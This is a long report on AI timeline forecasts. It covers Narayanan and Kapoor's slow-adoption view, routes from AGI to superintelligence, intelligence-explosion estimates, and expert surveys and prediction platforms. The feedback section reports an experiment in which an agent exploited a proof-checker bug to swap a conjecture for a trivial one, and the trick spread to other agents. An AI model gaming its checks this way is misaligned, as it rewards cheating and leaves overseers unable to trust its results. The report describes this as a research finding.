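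Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change is strongest for fields such as medicine, where progress depends on patients and trials. It is much weaker for AI research, which depends mostly on an AI company's own computers. The company still needs the rest of the economy for money and chips, but slow adoption elsewhere won't stop it if it can keep accelerating its research with the chips it already has. If it needs ever more chips, customers have to adopt AI quickly enough to pay for them, so the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to AI research too.

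In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor gave self-improvement more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. The organisation will study progress towards self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's effects on society. Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones.

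Their evidence includes an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers. This agrees with METR's finding in November that AI models couldn't design useful new evaluations. But two papers are a small sample and can't show that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures on its researchers' real requests show AI improving quickly on at least some work outside benchmarks.

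Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor suggests that this hasn't happened yet, though an assistant could fail at video editing and still be useful for most other things.

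### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of *AI 2027*'s authors. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Most of them depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

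Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Until then, people whose tasks AI took over could usually move to other tasks, and automating part of AI research would speed up the research as a whole only moderately. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed it within a decade, because it could learn the new tasks faster than people could. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that. They think strong AGI would have to develop gradually through real-world use, and that if it came within a decade, their framework would have failed.

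All five also wanted independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They thought rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

Some of their shared predictions have held up well. They thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to that level on ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such scores wouldn't mean AI could do the corresponding jobs, so they don't have to revise their view.

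Another shared prediction looks much less secure. All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also bring AI closer to independent discovery, although an expert still chose the direction of the most thoroughly checked proof.

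### Which forecasts the account contradicts

Narayanan and Kapoor's account conflicts most directly with forecasts that AI will change society suddenly. It contradicts the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the world is transformed months after research is automated. It also contradicts forecasts that the economy will double every few weeks and that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, a prediction Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many heads of AI companies. It doesn't contradict Cotra's original median of 2050 for transformative AI, since that leaves 25 years for the technology to spread.

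METR's time horizons could keep doubling every four months without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Even an AI that took over most programming or AI research in 2027 would be compatible with slow change elsewhere, although it would severely test their answer on self-improvement. Surveys about when machines could do a job, rather than when employers will use them for it, also measure something different from what Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting.

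The two authors also make a claim about what AI will be able to do, which evidence about how quickly people adopt it can't support. In the joint statement, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, until 2075 or later. If those jobs include office jobs, they disagree even with the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who expects AGI by 2050.

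## Routes from human-level to superhuman AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay ahead of AI in many jobs for decades. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind instead suppose that someone builds human-level AI, then ask how it could become superintelligent and what might prevent that. They don't forecast a date for either step.

They set a low bar for AGI, which only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a very high one for ASI, which has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, an ASI would reliably do better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on it for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The standard specifies 2010 technology because experts with later technology might build an ASI and let it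 solve the problem. AI that only matched top experts at everything, like the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, would fall between AGI and ASI.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as AI that performs as well without people's help as with it. This is closer to the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But this definition could be much harder to meet, since people may become far more capable by using AI.

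### Why AI might pass human level quickly

AI's abilities are uneven, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. By the time its weakest skills reach the median person's level, its strongest will be far above that level. For example, language models can already read several books in seconds.

AI also has advantages because it is software. More compute can make it think faster or hold more in working memory, and its developer can move it to better hardware. The developer can also copy it along with everything it has learned, whereas each new human specialist needs years of training.

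Suppose a company trains one human-level model and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, but the copies can work all of them. The number of years of full-time human work they do each year is

$$100{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{168}{40} = 4.2 \text{ million}$$

The copies would do 300,000 years of work in 26 days, which would take a group of 30,000 experts a decade. If one copy spent a month learning to use a new instrument, the company could save its memory and give it to the others.

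The calculation counts hours but not ability. A hundred thousand average workers can't necessarily do what a research institute does, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues also mention an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication may help people think, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world and each other. Machines that exchange data quickly may never need to form such ideas.

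### Four routes to superintelligence

The routes that Genewein and colleagues describe can all operate at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

| Route | Main uncertainty | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, more data and larger models | How much ability the extra scale adds | Money, chips, energy, scarce data, diminishing returns |
| A change of method | What researchers will discover, and when | Ideas get harder to find and expensive to test at scale |
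| Many cooperating AI systems | Which tasks groups do better than individuals | Coordination, and compute for every copy |
| Recursive improvement | Whether progress accelerates or fades | Slow experiments, poor feedback, diminishing returns |

Forecasters have a historical series to fit a curve to only for the first route. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. METR's study of Anthropic provides a first measurement of recursive improvement, but a single change in slope is far too little data for fitting a forecast.

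Even the data on compute are only a partial guide, because they all come from systems below human level. A forecaster who extends the trend from AGI to ASI has to assume that more compute will keep increasing ability beyond the range of the data.

Training data could run short before compute does. Models can also train on their own output, but if this is done carelessly, they can stop improving or get worse. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero avoided this by searching through possible continuations to find better moves than its first choices. It then trained to choose those moves with less searching, which improved its later searches. Language models can do something similar by thinking for longer and learning from their best answers, as long as there is a way to tell which answers are best.

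A change of method could reduce the need for data or compute. Genewein and colleagues separate additions to today's models, such as better memory and continual learning, from a complete break, such as a new kind of network running on brain-like chips. They expect AGI to need some of the additions, which many researchers are already working on. A complete break is nearly impossible to forecast. A new method might show its advantage only in a large training run. A company would have to pay for that run before knowing whether the method worked, and would have to use chips and software designed for the old method.

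AI might need a new method partly because of what co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the "abstraction barrier". AI trained on human writing learns concepts that people have already formed, and it may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. But nobody alive before Newton could have done so either, because physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and observations, so this thought experiment shows less than it seems to. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a fairer test that would give an AI only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

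AIs could surpass human level by cooperating, even if no single model gets much better. A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, and a company of AIs might need fewer layers of management because its chief executive could talk to every worker directly. It would also keep getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

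Groups of people gain from working in parallel and from having different skills. Today's groups of AI agents gain mainly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, so it is unclear whether a million copies of a model would have many more good ideas than a thousand. The work of coordinating them could also grow faster than the benefit.

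Recursive improvement can happen in three ways. AI can write better training code or design better chips. It can produce proofs, software and other data that later models use or learn from. Groups of AIs can divide their work more efficiently and use the compute they save to run more specialists. Whether any of this becomes self-sustaining depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than improvements get harder to find.

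Genewein and colleagues think that research becoming harder may be only a minor obstacle. According to a study they cite, keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. They say this increase should take just over a year "at the same cost", but admit that the growth rate includes extra spending on hardware. Without that spending, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and the increase takes almost two years. Training that many people would still take much longer, but extra AI researchers add only more thinking, and research also needs results from experiments.

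### What could slow or limit the rise

Some experiments can't go any faster, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build. If a project spends 70% of its time on experiments and 30% on thinking, instantaneous thinking would make it only about 1.4 times as fast. Superhuman AI could save more time by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations. But nobody can yet simulate a living organism precisely enough to replace real tests.

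Other problems get much harder as they grow. Suppose an AI has to choose which of *n* packages to load onto a plane, and checks all 2ⁿ combinations. Each extra package doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more. Measurement has similar limits. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments ten times as precise will extend the forecast by only about a week.

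These limits may matter less than they seem to, because a good approximation is often enough. No computer can check every possible game of chess, yet chess programs easily beat the best human players. Genewein and colleagues also list firm limits from physics and logic, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They point out that we can't tell from such limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and try it.

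Feedback may be a more immediate obstacle. Developers improve AI by scoring its work, which becomes harder when no person is skilled enough to judge it. AI may also find ways to raise its score without doing better work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott.

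This result is discouraging for recursive improvement because mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check. Training the next model on those scores would have rewarded cheating. The boycott offers some hope that AI can help supervise AI, but the agents that objected had no power to stop the others.

Unreliable environments can also hold AI back. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an agent that must complete six steps to buy something for a company, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If outdated stock lists and similar problems make each step fail 10% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). They argue that AI needs environments with consistent, checkable responses, and that commercial supply networks could provide them. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs such networks, though they say their argument applies to any platform.

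This formula, like LeCun's for errors in long answers, assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole purchase succeeds 94% of the time. A better agent can therefore make up for much of the unreliability when mistakes are visible and reversible, but not when it has already made one it can't undo, such as paying the wrong supplier.

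People could also slow AI down on purpose. Genewein and colleagues think a serious accident or public backlash might lead to limits on AI research, but that competition between companies and countries could override those limits.

### How large a software explosion could be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the speed and size of recursive improvement once AI can do all AI research. They assume that the company developing the AI gets no more compute after that point. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone will then produce more than three years' AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten years' progress in that time.

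A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which came from more compute as well as better software. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of tenfold a year, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by 1,000, and ten years multiplies it by 10 billion.

The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, the return to research *r*, and how far software can improve. The table shows how much *r* matters if software can improve without limit. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year before automation, that automation initially makes it grow eight times as fast, and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research.

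| Return to research, *r* | Time to three years of progress | Time to ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 years | Thousands of years |
| 1 | 9 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 months |

With an *r* of 1.2 or more, ten years of progress comes soon after three. Davidson and Houlden still consider ten years far less likely than three, partly because returns in their model shrink as software approaches its limits. If software could improve only a millionfold in total, ten years of progress would be impossible whatever the value of *r*, but three years would still be possible. The chance of a very large explosion is therefore especially sensitive to where those limits are.

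This is also the least certain part of the forecast. One author said in a comment that they had asked various people how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency and had others review the answers. He agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, with more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". The 20% is probably too low by the authors' own reasoning, though nobody has the data to say by how much. The 60% depends less on the limits than on *r*, which could still be below 1.

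### Chollet's argument against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that intelligence depends on a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He held that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation and that our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He also argued that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so we shouldn't expect a single AI to do so.

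He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people are specialised in being human, much as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, whereas ours has many. Take a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a simple learning rule estimates the chance of heads as

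$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the learning rule's estimate of the chance of heads is 67%. The rule does no better than chance on a fair coin, but it soon does well on a coin with any steady bias. A method that always guesses 73% does well on only one kind of coin. The learning rule is more general in every way that matters in practice, and a person who can also spot alternating heads and tails is more general still. Unlike octopuses, people can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it.

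Yudkowsky's reply defeats Chollet's argument from the theorem but answers his argument from culture less completely. Chollet had cited children who grew up without human contact and never learned to speak. Yudkowsky answered that there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to develop without other people, because other people were nearly always there. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. Most of what a civilisation knows came from slower and less certain feedback.

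Language models have since weakened Chollet's argument in a different way. They learn from civilisation's written record, so AI doesn't have to start as an isolated brain. Companies can also run many AIs that share their discoveries. Even if intelligence belongs mostly to civilisations, a civilisation of AIs could surpass ours. Genewein and colleagues describe this cooperative route.

Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but only at the linear pace of other scientific achievements. The philosopher David Thorstad also disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

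Linear progress could still be very fast. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces the same amount of progress. If effort grows 4% a year, it doubles about every 18 years. If AI makes effort grow tenfold a year, it doubles more than three times a year, and progress is almost 60 times as fast. Progress would be linear, as Chollet expects, and AI could go far beyond human level within a few years. Getting there would take longer if most of the effort had to go into physical experiments, which companies can't multiply tenfold every year.

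## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms combine dates from many people, who may rely on a formal model, a trend or intuition. Epoch AI compared ten forecasts and found that those based on judgement tended to have earlier dates than those based on models. The five judgement-based forecasts had medians between 2039 and 2060, while the five model-based forecasts had medians of 2052 or later. Combining many answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but the result depends on who answers, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

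### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the latest survey, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

Half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the chance that it will happen within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

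The table shows these dates for the two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" (every task) and "full automation of labor" (every occupation). The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
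| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for several generations before it can do every job. Taken literally, the two forecasts make little sense together. They make more sense if most respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, so that the question influences their answer.

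*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which differed depending on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. People asked for the year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median answer 20 years away. People asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The answers about occupations were even further apart. People who gave a year put the 50% chance 70 years away, but people who gave a probability saw only a 10% chance within 50 years.

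Wording alone could therefore make a single date from these surveys wrong by decades. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts kept its main questions much the same. Since 2022, the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task has moved 18 years earlier, and the date for every occupation has moved 66 years earlier.

Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and takes the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

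Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years that the 2023 survey gave for every task and much shorter than the 93 years it gave for every occupation.

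The median respondent thought a sudden jump to superintelligence was unlikely, giving a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. In *AI 2027*, the equivalent step takes months.

The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Its newest answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026. Respondents gave them when the leading model, OpenAI's o1, had a 50% time horizon of 40 minutes.

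In December 2024, 34% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and the same share chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but their questions and samples differ. Support for slowing AI also doesn't show when researchers expect it to reach human level.

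### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting other events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked members for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does.

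The forecasts use a demanding definition, under which the AI has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, and superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Including it gives

$$P(\text{AGI by year } y) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by year } y \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

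The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The median expert gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it passes 62.5% around 2057.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The condition therefore makes the experts' median about seven years earlier. This figure is approximate, because it comes from multiplying the medians of two separate questions and assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their overall median is in the mid-2050s.

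Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear judge, but it can also cause confusion. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. Reading these shares as probabilities is a mistake, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for a probability.

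Wording affects superforecasters too. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. A survey after the tournament used a definition of AGI that required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, and the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

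A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so its forecast dates can change after news much faster than a survey's. It has two main questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass several tests.

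The easier question is about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a text-based Turing test, solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university admissions exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. It must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which would be hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car using a robot.

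In July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The harder question's median had been 2039 in October 2022, according to Epoch AI, and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. It moved about eight years earlier in three years, then slightly later while AI was improving very quickly at software and mathematics. The harder question's robotics test may explain the later shift, since forecasters who expect that test to be passed last have little reason to change their dates when AI gets better at programming.

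Neither question tests long projects or original research, so Metaculus forecasters could give an early date and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel a much later one, even if both groups have the same view of AI.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon can be checked much sooner than its AGI dates. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours.

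| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. The longest 80% horizon on the chart that Ramez Naam reproduced in November was 4 hours, about 18% above the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

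The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months for the rest of 2026, the rate METR originally estimated in early 2025. If it doubled every four months, the more recent rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The experts' date for eight hours is harder to defend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, or about three years per doubling. They in effect predicted a severe slowdown starting in 2027. Naam inferred from another index that OpenAI's models already had an 80% horizon of about 9 hours on METR's tasks in autumn 2026. If he is right, AI passed eight hours about four years before the experts' median date.

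Forecasters also expected slower progress in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, appeared in November 2026. This forecast is less clearly wrong than the time horizon forecast, because a 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out success in 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus did no better, having expected a proof in 2035.

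The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The panel's views have changed only slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

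Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later from one survey to the next. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016. By the later surveys, the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three.

### Do errors about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

An expert can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the jobs that are hardest for AI. These may involve working with other people for months or making judgements that nobody can check quickly, and METR's tasks test neither.

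The errors still matter if the same assumptions led to both forecasts. Suppose experts chose 2050 because they expected AI to keep improving at the rate implied by a seven-month doubling time. If the true doubling time is four months and stays there, the 24-year wait shrinks to about 14 years, and the date moves to 2040. If only half the wait depends on the abilities that benchmarks measure, the date moves to 2045. The date doesn't move if the experts already expected AI to do very well on benchmarks long before it could do every job.

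The record is therefore a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel's median, but it can't alone justify a date of 2027. The panel also answered before the most important evidence of 2026, including the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Its next AGI forecasts will show whether experts think this evidence is very relevant to the hardest jobs.

### If AI matched the best researchers

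*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to find out what evidence would change their minds.

They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet the test. The faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic was equivalent to about 85-fold a year.

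The table shows the median probability each group gave to this acceleration, first without any condition and then assuming AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at month-long research | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their answer. The experts' median barely moved, so they either already expected AI to reach this level or didn't think it would be enough to triple the pace. They gave a tripling a better than even chance only under the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

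Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. This is consistent with METR's emphasis on longer tasks, although the month-long projects were also more open-ended than the day-long ones.

Cunningham and colleagues compare these answers with a prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, especially if scarce compute limited that progress.

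The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen to the rest of the world. METR asked about extreme events such as a COVID-scale disaster, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when METR told them to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

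Most of the experts took a tripling of progress to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether a tripling meant AGI, and thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects. The exact medians aren't reliable, because there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. But the disagreement about AI's effects on society is much too large to come from different forecasts of AI progress alone, so better measurements of AI research probably wouldn't resolve it.
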